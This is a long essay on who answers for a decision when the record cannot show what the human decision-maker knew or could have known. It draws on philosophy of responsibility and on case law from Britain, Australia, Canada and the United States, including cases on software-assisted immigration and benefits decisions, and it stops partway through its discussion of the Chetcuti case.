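# Responsibility for a decision when no evidence shows what the human decision-maker was able to know

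## What a decision-maker knew, could have known and can prove

Public bodies, hospitals and companies often name one person as the maker of a decision that other people or software largely prepared. The person named, whether by the organisation or by law, is the *decision-maker of record*. When the decision proves wrong, who should answer for it usually depends on what that person knew, and sometimes no evidence exists to show this. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, and many of the leading court cases concern ministers and officials who worked from summaries that their own staff had written.

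### The benefits officer

Later sections return to the following invented case. A man applies for a disability benefit and encloses a letter from his hospital consultant saying that he cannot walk more than a few metres. The department runs his application through a program that produces a one-page summary, which does not mention the letter. A benefits officer reads the summary, finds no medical evidence in it and signs a refusal. The program is a *decision-support system*, software that sorts, summarises or recommends while a human formally decides. The officer is the *human in the loop*, a person whom an organisation places in an automated process to review, approve or correct its output.

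A year later the man's lawyer finds the letter in the department's archive. The department still has the summary and the signed refusal, but it kept no *audit log*, a system's record of what it displayed, what each user did, and when. So nobody can tell whether the officer's screen showed a link to the letter, whether her account had permission to open it, or how long she had for the case. She has signed hundreds of refusals since and does not remember this one.

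British asylum caseworkers already work in a similar way. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, reports that since April 2026 all of them have had a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presented the tool as an aid for decision-makers. During the pilot, specialists checked every summary before a caseworker used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. In live use, Open Rights Group found, Home Office experts looked at only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. The minister Alex Norris (2026), in the written answer *Asylum*, told Parliament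 that the Home Office had designed the tool around the "Human in the Loop" principle and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim. That identifies the caseworker as the person who decides, but it does not show whether a particular caseworker noticed a missing fact or could have noticed it.

For the benefits officer, too, it helps to separate what she knew, what she could have known, and what anyone can now prove about either. Her *actual knowledge* is whatever was in her mind when she signed. The *available information* is what she could have seen and understood with the time, access and skill she had, so a letter one click away may still have been unavailable to her if she had four minutes per case or could not read clinical shorthand. These can differ from what can be proved and from each other, as these versions of her case illustrate.

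| What happened | Did she know of the letter? | Could she have known? | What can anyone prove now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She read the letter and ignored it; no log exists | Yes | Yes | Nothing either way |
| She had the link and the time but never clicked; no log exists | No | Yes | Nothing either way |
| Her account could not open the letter; no log exists | No | No | Nothing either way |
| She had the link and the time but never clicked; a full log exists | No | Yes | She could have opened it and did not |
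| Her account could not open the letter; the access settings survive | No | No | She could not have opened it |

An officer who read the letter and ignored it behaved badly. One who never opened it was perhaps careless, and one whose account was locked may have done nothing wrong. Without a log, all three leave the same summary and signature.

### What "responsible" can mean

Responsibility is hard to assign in such cases partly because people use the word for several different relations. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

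Causing an outcome is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, even if it is not the main cause. The officer's signature meets this test, as do the program's omission and the department's choice to buy the program. A program can therefore be causally responsible. In their framework, it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and it cannot be legally responsible, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons.

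A role consists of the tasks and duties that go with a post. The officer has a duty to consider the evidence, which the department may state in her job description. Porter and colleagues propose that an organisation should state such a duty clearly, fit it to the context, make it achievable with the support the person has, and keep it from clashing with their other duties. A duty to check the medical evidence is not achievable if the officer's account cannot open medical letters, and it clashes with her other duties if she must also clear forty cases a day.

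A person is blameworthy for an outcome only if she was a cause of it, could have acted otherwise, did not act in excusable ignorance, and fell short of a standard of care or respect that others could expect of her. Someone who caused harm while holding the relevant post may therefore not be blameworthy.

Legal liability follows its own rules. In negligence, the most common route to compensation for carelessness in English-speaking legal systems, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Some regulatory offences require no intention or knowledge, and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong. Porter and colleagues leave public law out of their scheme, which matters for the benefits officer because a court reviewing her refusal could cancel it without finding anyone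 liable.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires possible consequences because without them the actor is only supplying information. The definition does not require fault. An officer who did everything properly still owes the claimant's tribunal an explanation, and so does her department. If she cannot remember the case and the department kept no log, they still owe that explanation but neither can give a good one.

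### The knowledge condition

Blame depends more directly on a person's state of mind than the other senses of responsibility do. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if she had enough control over what she did and knew, or could reasonably have known, what mattered. The second requirement is the *knowledge condition*, which philosophers often call the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless the mistake was his fault.

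The encyclopedia entry lists four things of which John might need to be aware: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to him. Philosophers dispute each item and how conscious the awareness must be. Some require the person to have the relevant belief actively in mind when acting. Others accept a dormant belief, such as a babysitter's knowledge of a child's allergy that slips her mind at mealtime. For consequences, many think it is enough that the person could reasonably have foreseen them, whether or not she did.

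Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, adopt a version that fits people who work with software, in which a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know it "under relevant descriptions". In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects an applicant named April because an accredited hiring program ranked her low. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has no way of telling. He knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. The benefits officer likewise knew that she was refusing a claim, but whether she was in a position to know that the claim had medical support depends on the link, the permissions and the minutes.

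The choice of version therefore determines which missing fact matters most. If blame requires actual awareness, the officer who read the letter is directly to blame and the officer who never clicked is not, though she may be to blame for not looking. If being in a position to know is enough, both may be to blame, and an investigator needs to find out what the officer could see or open on her screen more than what she was thinking. The officer with the locked account has an excuse on either version, provided she had no other way to learn of the letter and was not at fault for failing to look for one. Courts sometimes go further and treat people as knowing what they ought to have found out, which lawyers call *constructive knowledge*. Such a ruling concerns a person's duties and can apply even if she had no idea that anything was missing.

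### Doubt and the burden of proof

The philosopher who wrote the treadmill story stipulated that John was ignorant. A tribunal that hears the claimant's case has no such stipulation about whether the officer saw the letter. Courts handle this kind of doubt with the *burden of proof*, the rule that determines which side loses if nobody can establish a fact. In *In re B (Children)* (2008), a House of Lords case about child protection, Lord Hoffmann compared fact-finding to a binary system in which "the only values are 0 and 1". A judge is not allowed to find that something might have happened. If the party with the burden fails to prove that something happened, the court treats it as not having happened.

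If the claimant must prove that the officer could have opened the letter but cannot do so, the tribunal proceeds as if she could not have opened it. If the department must instead prove that she could not have opened it, and cannot do so either, the tribunal proceeds as if she could. The record is equally empty in both cases, so the finding depends on who bears the burden of proof and does not establish what was on her screen.

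Judges are sometimes reluctant to find that the evidence leaves a question in doubt. In *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)* (1985), a dispute about how a lost ship came to have a hole in its hull, the trial judge felt compelled to choose between two explanations although he thought both highly improbable. In the House of Lords, Lord Brandon held that the judge had overlooked a "third alternative", which was that the evidence left the cause in doubt and the shipowners, who had the burden of proof, had therefore failed to meet it.

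But such outcomes are uncommon. Lord Sumption (2018), in a Supreme Court judgment about damaged cargo, wrote that courts "very rarely decide issues of fact on the burden of proof", because the trial judge can usually find some persuasive evidence, however slight. In the officer's case, that evidence might be a training manual with a picture of the screen, or a colleague who used the same account settings. A court may also draw an *adverse inference*, a conclusion it reaches more readily because a party failed to produce evidence that it could have. Still, Lord Sumption was writing about commercial litigation, where both sides can pay for experts and searches. A tribunal that hears one refused claimant will probably have less evidence.

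Outside court, nobody has to decide whether the officer was at fault. The officer's manager can honestly say that she does not know, though the claimant may find that answer hard to accept.

### The responsibility gap and the evidence gap

Discussions of AI often describe cases like this as responsibility gaps. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004) for a narrower problem. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing "the particular facts" around the action. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that specifies what it will do. Control then passes from the manufacturer to the operator, who is responsible for what the machine does if it works as specified. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible. But if a machine keeps learning after delivery, no manual can specify its behaviour. Matthias imagines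 a Mars vehicle that learns from its own video images which ground is safe, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to do so. The programmer wrote a sound algorithm, and the vehicle acted on data it gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed.

He also considered adding a human checker to a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He called this "the trivial solution" and set it aside because the program was for places without a specialist to do the checking. The benefits officer is such a checker. Her presence closes the gap only if she had the whole file, because she could then have compared it with the program's output and caught the omission, even if nobody could have predicted it.

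A *responsibility gap* occurs when harm is done and no one meets the conditions for being responsible. It does not require AI. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for an outcome only if she had an action available that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. They apply this test to American states where a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if the clemency board and the governor both support the petition. Suppose both oppose it and DNA analysis later proves the prisoner innocent. Neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so on this test neither is responsible. The test is demanding, and Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that one could instead hold both responsible, since each took a step that guaranteed the death. But the example already specifies who decided what, so better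 evidence would not change the test's result.

An *evidence gap* is a situation in which someone may meet the conditions for being responsible, but no available evidence can show whether they do. In discussing harms with many contributors, Baum and colleagues similarly distinguish the difficulty of determining who is responsible from doubt about whether anyone is. The officer's case is an evidence gap. She may simply be at fault, if she read the letter, or there may be a responsibility gap, if her account was locked and nobody else was at fault for locking it or for the faulty summary.

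Responsibility gaps and evidence gaps need different remedies. To close a responsibility gap, an organisation has to change the work before the next decision, for instance by giving the officer the full file, time to read it and authority to depart from the summary. Where that is impossible, society can do without the machine or share the cost of its errors, as Matthias notes it already does through taxation and insurance when an accident is nobody's fault. An evidence gap requires records made at the time, or a rule about who loses when there are none. Neither remedy closes the other gap. If an officer's account was locked, a perfect log would establish her innocence but leave the claimant with nobody to blame. Giving her full access without keeping a log would put her in a position to know but leave her unable to prove what she did.

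Part of the evidence gap is also easier to close than the rest. Matthias observes in a footnote that people have to infer one another's knowledge and beliefs from behaviour, which limits what any record can establish about actual knowledge. But the department could have recorded permissions, links and minutes, because these are facts about a computer system.

### Four views of who should answer

Lawyers and philosophers have given four main answers to the question of who should answer for such a decision.

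- The office answers, through the reasons it gave and the record it kept, and courts should not normally inquire into what the individual official had in mind.
- The decision-maker of record must be able to show that she really considered the matter, and a signature alone does not show it.
- People should not bear blame for what they could not have known, a principle that some philosophers extend by arguing that a reviewer needs an explanation of the software's output before she can be responsible for relying on it.
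- Failing to find out is itself the fault when a person, or the organisation that arranged her work, ought to have made sure that she could know.

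## The view that the office answers through its reasons and its record

A court that takes this view compares the reasons an official gave with the file and does not ask what the official was thinking. If the reasons deal sensibly with the main evidence, the decision stands. Otherwise, the court cancels it and the office has to decide again.

The benefits officer's case shows why this view appeals to judges. She refused the claim because she found no medical evidence, but the consultant's letter is in the department's archive. Anyone can compare the two and see that the stated reason is wrong. Nobody needs a log of her screen or her memory of the day, so the lack of evidence about what she could have known does not prevent a new decision. The claimant has the same case whether she ignored the letter, never clicked the link or had a locked account. That seems fair to him, since his letter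 mattered equally in all three.

There are other arguments for not inquiring into her state of mind. Parliament gives a power to an office, and the person who held that office may have retired by the time anyone complains. An official who does testify a year later will remember little and has a motive to remember being careful. Judges also worry about candour. If officials expected lawyers to question them about every early doubt, they would probably stop writing their doubts down, which would make their decisions worse.

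### The Morgan cases

American courts came to this position from nearly the opposite one. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that market agencies, firms that sold livestock on commission, could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence, relying on conversations with his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held, in an opinion by Chief Justice Hughes, that the statute required a hearing and that "the one who decides must hear". Staff could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person who decided had to consider it. The Secretary's account of his procedure in the order did not settle whether he had done so.

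The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that the case went back to the trial court, where the Secretary answered written questions and then testified along with several of his assistants. He had dipped into the bulky record and discussed the case with staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck the order down because officials who had argued the government's side had drafted the findings he adopted, and the agencies never had a chance to see those findings and reply. It did not strike the order down because he had read too little. Hughes added that if the Secretary gave the hearing the law required, it was not a court's role to probe his mental processes.

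In a later round of the dispute, the trial court nevertheless let the agencies' lawyers question the Secretary under oath about how much of the record he had studied and how he had consulted his subordinates. Justice Frankfurter wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that the trial court should never have allowed this. He compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how they reached a judgment. In 1907 the Supreme Court had already declined to subject the Secretary of the Interior to an "inquisition into his mental processes" when a man challenged him over an allotment of land.

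Officials still had a duty to consider the evidence, but after 1941 a challenger could rarely question the official, the only witness who knew whether they had complied. The Supreme Court kept two exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a dispute about a highway through a park in Memphis. A court may allow questioning if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or if the official left no findings and there is no other way to learn why they acted. An office that gives no reasons therefore risks having its officials questioned. The benefits officer did give a reason, so an American court would probably not allow a challenger to question her.

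Without the official's testimony, courts rely on the *presumption of regularity*. They assume that officials have done their duty until a challenger produces clear evidence that they have not. This works like a burden of proof, so the government wins the point when nobody can show whether an official considered the evidence. The presumption is based on long experience that officials mostly do their jobs and government lawyers mostly tell judges the truth.

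In 2025 and 2026 that experience became harder to rely on. Some federal district judges hearing cases against the Trump administration found that the government had given them unreliable accounts of what it had done, and said they could no longer extend the usual trust. Those cases concerned matters such as deportations and federal funding, which are very different from routine benefit claims, and other courts kept applying the presumption. But they expose a weakness in this view, because a judge who may not question the official and cannot trust the official's department can rely only on documents, most of which the department wrote.

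### Whose knowledge counts as the minister's

British and Australian courts faced the same problem, that ministers sign far more than they can read, and dealt with it mainly by treating a minister and a department as one. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a factory requisitioned during the war complained that a civil servant had made the decision and the minister had never considered it. Lord Greene held that an official's decision counts as the minister's own, because no minister could personally attend to so many functions, and that the minister answers to Parliament for it. This *Carltona principle* concerns who may decide, and leaves open what a minister who decides personally is taken to know.

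Courts can treat knowledge held by staff or an organisation as the decision-maker's own, which is called *imputed knowledge*. The classic statement comes from *Bushell v Environment Secretary* (1981). Objectors to a new motorway complained that the minister had relied on his department's revised traffic forecasts without reopening the public inquiry, and the House of Lords ruled against them. Lord Diplock said that Parliament gives such decisions to the holder of an office, who can draw on a whole department, and that the civil servants' collective knowledge "is to be treated as the minister's own knowledge".

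Taken literally, that sentence would excuse almost any bad briefing. If an official leaves a vital fact out of a summary, the department still knows it. The department's knowledge is the minister's, so the minister "knew" the fact and must have taken it into account.

The High Court of Australia rejected this argument in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A mining company had written to earlier ministers to correct a commissioner's account of how badly a grant of Aboriginal land would damage its uranium interests. The department's summary for the new minister left the correction out, and he approved the grant. The court held the decision invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs reasoned that if a minister relies entirely on a summary, and it omits a material fact he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider that fact. Justice Brennan agreed that ministers may rely on their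 departments, but said that if a department fails to mention such a fact, the minister's "ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision".

The Court of Appeal in England reached a similar position in *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health* (2005). Ministers had banned kava-kava, a herbal remedy linked to liver damage, and a trade body complained that officials had not properly told the ministers about evidence from a leading expert on complementary medicine. Lord Justice Sedley refused to read *Bushell* as widely as the government wanted, because a minister could then lawfully decide a matter she knew nothing about as long as someone in her department knew all about it. The trade body still lost because the law did not require ministers to consider the information they had missed.

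So a minister can rely on the department's expertise, as in *Bushell*, but if the law required her to consider a fact, the department's awareness of it does not count as hers. She still answers for the department's mistakes. This rule is stricter for the office than it first appears, and it applies without any inquiry into fault. The minister in *Peko-Wallsend* lost even though he had no idea that anything was missing.

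The rule does not cover everything the department holds. The Federal Court of Australia's *TPTN v Assistant Minister for Immigration* (2026) concerned a New Zealander who had lived in Australia since he was eight and lost his visa after convictions for family violence. A tribunal restored the visa in March 2025, but that July the Assistant Minister personally overrode the tribunal and cancelled it again. He had not seen some of the material the man had given the tribunal, including certificates from rehabilitation courses and letters from witnesses. The government accepted that this material was in the Assistant Minister's *constructive possession*, meaning that the law treated it as his although it had never reached him.

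Justice Neskovcin held that the Assistant Minister nonetheless had no general obligation to consider all such material, or even the most recent of it, a point made in an earlier case, *Chetcuti*. The man's complaint was also weaker than it sounds. The Assistant Minister had read the tribunal's finding that the man had recovered from a serious drug dependency, so he had the gist of the bundle, and nobody argued that the department's summary was inaccurate. The statute also excluded the ordinary rules of fair hearing. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the application.

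*TPTN* means that a claimant cannot win merely by finding an unread document in the archive. He has to show that the law required the office to consider it. The man with the consultant's letter should not find this difficult, because the letter is medical evidence that he sent in himself and it bears directly on whether he qualifies.

### McQueen and the photographed signature

In most of these disputes, nobody knows how much the minister read. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia did know, and decided that the amount made no difference.

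Joseph McQueen, an American with an Australian partner and children in his care, lost his visa in 2019 because of drug convictions. He asked the minister to restore it. The department prepared a 13-page submission summarising his case and a 15-page draft of reasons for refusing. It attached 213 pages, including his handwritten request, letters from his partner and children, certificates from courses, and a parole board's finding that he "would not present an unacceptable risk to the safety of the community".

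The minister, Alex Hawke, could have left the decision to an official, in which case McQueen could have appealed to a tribunal. By deciding personally, Hawke removed that appeal. Boughey (2024), in *Departmental advice in ministerial decision-making*, reports that Hawke decided 30 hours and 20 minutes after he received the papers, a period in which he also travelled from Canberra to Sydney. He circled his choices, signed beside the "sign here" stickers, and made no other mark. The department learned of the decision from a photograph showing the signed page in a ring binder, open on somebody's lap in a car.

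He signed reasons stating that he had considered McQueen's representations and documents. The trial judge and the appeal judges found instead that he had read only the submission and the draft, and the government no longer disputed this finding by the time the case reached the High Court of Australia.

At trial, Justice Colvin rejected the claim that Hawke had *rubber-stamped* the decision, which means approving a prepared decision without considering its merits. But he held that a minister who makes a decision personally must also deliberate personally, and that this meant reading what McQueen had written. The three judges of the Full Federal Court agreed. They described representations like McQueen's as "an exercise in persuasion" by someone with the odds against him, and thought that a plea in a man's own handwriting might move a reader in a way that a typed summary would not. A summary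 also contains someone else's opinion of what matters. McQueen could not appeal to a tribunal, so he would have no later chance to explain or add anything.

All seven judges of the High Court of Australia disagreed. The statute required the minister to consider the representations but did not say how, and they saw no reason to depart from *Peko-Wallsend*. A minister may read only a summary if it is accurate and gives "a full account of the essential content". McQueen's lawyers had not identified any error in this summary or any representation that it left out. Five of the judges accepted that the originals might have left a different impression, but said that this was not an error of law. They also pointed out that the Full Court had conceded that a minister need not read every page, but had never said how much reading would be enough.

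The other two, Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones, held that a challenger must prove the summary left out something so important that, without it, the minister cannot be said to have considered the representations at all. Differences of wording, emphasis or emotional force are not enough. The majority allowed some exceptions. Parliament can require a minister to read a document personally, and a minister whose department asks him to look at a document must at least consider doing so, a rule the judges took from *Carrascalao*.

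The result is easier to defend than the photograph suggests. If the summary was complete, Hawke had what he needed, and if a rule had required him to turn 213 pages, he could have done so without thinking. But the court also let the decision stand despite a signed statement that the minister had considered documents he had never looked at. The same judgment repeats the settled rule that a minister may adopt a department's draft reasons only if they "actually represent why" he decided as he did, and applying that rule requires asking what was in his mind.

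### Chinook

Canadian judges have had to apply the same approach to software. Since 2018, visa officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, have used a tool called Chinook to process a growing number of applications. According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), Chinook is built on Microsoft Excel, does not use AI, and neither makes nor recommends decisions. The legal scholar Paul Daly also writes in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that it probably should not be called AI.

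Chinook copies details such as age, marital status and purpose of visit from the department's main case system and lays them out in columns, with many applications on one sheet. A second module offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can edit. Officers can open the original documents, but Balakrishnan (2021), in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, reported from court papers that Chinook does not track whether they do. Assistants can type short summaries of an applicant's finances and travel history into the sheet for the officer who decides. The department told officers to delete the sheets every day, citing privacy. Officers first copy their reasons and any warning flags into the main system, but not their working notes.

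IRCC measured an efficiency gain of 18 to 30% in a sample of overseas offices in December 2020, and attributed it partly to shorter review times. It also maintains that officers review applications no less thoroughly than before. Both claims could be true, since much of the time saved came from avoiding a slow computer system, but nobody outside the department can check without a record of what officers opened. Refusal rates do not show whether reviews became less thorough either. Balakrishnan found that the share of study permit applications refused rose from 34% in 2018 to 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. A lawyer for one applicant blamed Chinook, but the pandemic also changed who was applying, and the rise could have several other causes.

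The first significant challenge was *Haghshenas v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), in the Federal Court of Canada. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada, argued that software had in effect refused his work permit. Justice Brown wrote that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, although the department does not describe Chinook that way. He held that the use of artificial intelligence was irrelevant because a visa officer had made the decision, and the court's task was to judge whether that decision was reasonable. Anything else, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance". The officer's notes contained specific objections, such as the lack of evidence in the business plan of any clients, and Justice Brown upheld the refusal.

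Two applicants whose refusals were easier to challenge won that June. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer, wanted to take an MBA. The officer's notes were largely stock sentences that seemed to come from Chinook. In the part specific to Safarian, the officer doubted his plan partly because he had held the same job for seven years. In the Federal Court of Canada's *Safarian v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Grammond called these reasons "devoid of logic". At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason, that the employer's letter appeared to describe the promised new job in the same words as the old one. The judge would not consider it, because the officer's notes did not mention it and nobody could tell whether the officer had thought of it. A court that does not ask what was in an official's mind also stops the government from adding better reasons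 afterwards, which benefits the applicant.

The same judge, Justice Grammond, decided *Khosravi v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) in the Federal Court of Canada five days later. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering for tourism and planned to open a resort hotel on family land in Iran. An officer refused her a permit to study hotel management in three stock sentences, one of which called the course redundant given her earlier studies. Justice Grammond inferred that the officer had picked out a few facts and ticked the boxes that matched them. He did not know whether Chinook was the cause, but his ruling did not depend on it. He wrote that using such a tool does not relieve officers of the duty to consider the whole application, and that a decision based on a "truncated vision" of it may well be unreasonable.

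Fatemah Mehrara, a chemical engineer whose workshop business had halted during the pandemic, wanted a management degree so that she could run a new business. The officer could not see why a self-employed person would go back to study. In *Mehrara v Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), her lawyers argued before the Federal Court of Canada that the record was incomplete without the deleted Chinook material. They also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers had considered all the evidence.

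Justice Battista refused both requests but still set the refusal aside, because the reasons did not address Mehrara's detailed account of her plans. In his view, the presumption does no great harm. If an officer's reasons omit an important piece of evidence, the omission is enough to show that the officer did not consider it, so the applicant does not need the officer's whole file. He accepted that the working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note", are evidence of how an officer was thinking. But he held that an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" when the court is reviewing the reasons. He also thought judicial review would become unworkable if judges had to read every passing thought.

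Mehrara's lawyers also wanted the record to include Chinook's *risk indicators*, warnings about patterns that the department associates with problems such as fraud. These can come from a separate data-mining tool that searches past applications. Under cross-examination, the officer testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were. The main system showed "N/A" for Mehrara's file, and the judge concluded that indicators had played no part. The "N/A" is good evidence for that conclusion, but the officer's answer shows that an officer can decide an application with the help of a tool without knowing what one of its functions is. The applicants learned this only by questioning her, a kind of inquiry that courts following the 1941 *Morgan* ruling try to avoid.

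Justice Battista ended by warning that other cases might need the material that Mehrara's did not, particularly where there are risk indicators. He added that the department's "systematic daily deletion" of everything the technology generated "may not reflect best practice". He wrote that public officials have to justify how they use their power, and that this requirement would be hollow without a basic understanding of how they use it.

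### What good reasons can hide

Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara all won without proving what an officer had looked at, and their wins lend considerable support to judging the office by its reasons. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude that complaining about the software in general achieves nothing, and that an applicant has to connect the software to a particular error.

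In all three cases, however, the written reasons were bad, and stock phrases that did not fit the facts showed that the officers had not considered them. An officer who spent thirty seconds on a file and signed three specific, sensible paragraphs drafted by somebody else would have passed. Specific reasons are evidence that a person thought about a case only if writing them requires thought from that person. Hawke's 15 pages were specific, but staff had written them before he made up his mind. Software that can draft fluent, tailored reasons for any outcome makes specific reasons even weaker evidence. A claimant could still use them to see what to dispute, but they would be very little evidence of whether the decision-maker of record had considered anything.

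The remedy is narrow too. The Federal Court of Canada sent Mehrara's application to a different officer, as it had with the other two, and nothing in the judgments stops the new officer from using the same spreadsheet. If a court never finds out why a letter went unread, it cannot tell the department to fix the permissions. Daly concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn how governments use such technology and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. That seems right, but accepting it means conceding that reasons and a file are not enough to hold an office to account for how it works.

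The argument from candour is a good one for protecting working notes, because officials would not write down their half-formed doubts if they knew that a court would read them. It does not apply to records of whether a program displayed a link or whether an account had permission to open a document, since those records reveal nothing about anybody's reasoning. Chinook's daily deletion removed both the sheet and the notes.

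### Summaries written by machines

Everything the courts have said about summaries assumes that people wrote them. Lord Diplock imputed a department's knowledge to its minister because career civil servants have knowledge and expertise, gathered over years, that a politician briefly in office lacks. Boughey argues that *McQueen* also assumes that summaries come from expert and impartial professionals. She doubts that this is always true even of people, citing inquiries that found Australian public servants too eager to tell ministers what they wanted to hear, including the royal commission on Robodebt, the government's unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

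Part of the law applies easily to machines. *McQueen* requires the summary to be accurate and contain the essentials, and a court can check that against the file whether a person or a program wrote it. If a program leaves out a fact that the law required the office to consider, *Peko-Wallsend* should apply as it would if a careless clerk had left it out, and the office would lose. It would be odd if a department could escape responsibility for an omission by using a program to write the summary.

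Courts presume that a summary is sound because they have long experience of the people who prepare them, and that trust is harder to transfer to a language model. Those people owe duties, can warn a minister that a particular attachment needs reading, and can explain later why they left something out. A language model has no comparable standing, and its record has to be established separately for each task. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, for example, specialists checked every summary, but in live use experts have looked at very few. A presumption that such a summary is complete would have to rest on checks like those in the pilot, and on someone continuing to do them.

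*Mehrara* points towards this distinction. Justice Battista was not concerned about Chinook because, "at least in its current iteration", it arranged information from the file and did not influence officers by "reworking or making characterizations about the evidence". A program that condenses a medical file into one page does influence officers in that way. His reasoning therefore does little to protect a department that relies on such a program and then discards what the officer saw.

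On this view, the department must answer for the refused disability claim. A tribunal should cancel the refusal because the department's file contains the medical evidence that the officer said she could not find. It would not matter whether she saw the letter or could have opened it, so the tribunal would neither blame nor clear her.

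## The view that a decision-maker must be able to show real consideration

On a stricter view than one that judges the office by its reasons, anyone with the power to decide also has a duty to think about the decision, and a signature is poor evidence that they did. The decision-maker's organisation should be able to explain what they looked at and for how long. If it could explain but does not, a court may count its silence against it.

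The main argument for this view is that the department holds the evidence. The man who was refused a disability benefit cannot inspect the officer's account, check her caseload for the day or ask her supervisor what the screen normally showed. The department can do all of this in an afternoon. If the court expects him to prove everything and infers nothing from the department's silence, the department is safest when it keeps few records and calls no witnesses. A rule that penalises silence gives the department a reason to find out what happened and tell the court.

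### What a court can infer from silence

The underlying maxim, stated by Lord Mansfield in *Blatch v Archer* (1774), is that a court should weigh evidence according to what one side could have produced and the other could have contradicted. A little evidence from someone who could get no more may therefore count for a lot, especially if the other side could easily have answered it.

The best-known Australian version of the idea comes from a case about a road accident. According to Survive Law's *Jones v Dunkel (1959) 101 CLR 298* (2021), Daryl Jones's husband died when his truck collided with another. She sued the other truck's owner, who did not call his driver as a witness. Under the rule named after her case, a court may infer that a missing witness would not have helped the party who failed to call them. If other evidence already supports an inference against that party, the court may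 also draw it more confidently.

*Inferences*, the Judicial Commission of New South Wales's guide for the state's judges, lists three conditions for drawing an inference from a witness's absence: one side would be expected to call the witness, the witness could shed light on the matter, and nobody has explained the absence. The guide's newest example is a 2026 case about an alleged battery by uniformed police, in which the state called none of the officers who took part or looked on. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should have drawn the inference. If the state's explanation was that it could not identify the officers, the state had to prove that.

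The rule allows a court to infer only that the missing evidence would not have helped the side that failed to produce it, not that it would have damaged that side's case. The inference also cannot fill a gap in the evidence or turn a guess into a finding, so a claimant needs some fact that supports his case before the other side's silence can help him. Suppose the benefits claimant shows that two of the officer's colleagues could not open medical letters from the same screen. If the department then calls nobody to say that her access was different, a tribunal can more confidently conclude that she could not open them either.

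### Eleven minutes

Frederick Chetcuti moved from Malta to Australia in 1948, when he was two, and later served 24 years in prison for murdering his wife. In March 2017, shortly before his sentence ended, the immigration minister cancelled his visa. Chetcuti went to court, the minister agreed to give way, and on the morning of 14 August a judge quashed the cancellation. The minister cancelled the visa again before half past ten. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019) turned on three times that morning:

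- At 9.16, Kristin McGill, who handled liaison between the department and the minister's office, emailed a colleague to say that the papers were on the minister's desk.
- At 10.14, a departmental lawyer emailed McGill that the court had quashed the old decision and that the minister was "now able to consider the submission".
- At 10.25, the minister signed the new cancellation and wrote the time on it.

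The papers came to about 130 pages, including a seven-page submission, 11 pages of draft reasons, a judge's sentencing remarks and reports from prison. The minister had about 32 seconds a page if he started at 9.16, and about five if he started at 10.14. The trial judge had needed more than 20 minutes to read one 46-page attachment, or at least 26 seconds a page. At that speed the whole bundle takes nearly an hour, so the minister had time to read it if he began soon after 9.16, but could not have read it if he began at 10.14.

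Nobody gave evidence about when the minister began. Chetcuti, who represented himself at the trial, had the burden of proof. The trial judge held that the minister could have started at any time after 9.16 and that Chetcuti had not proved otherwise.

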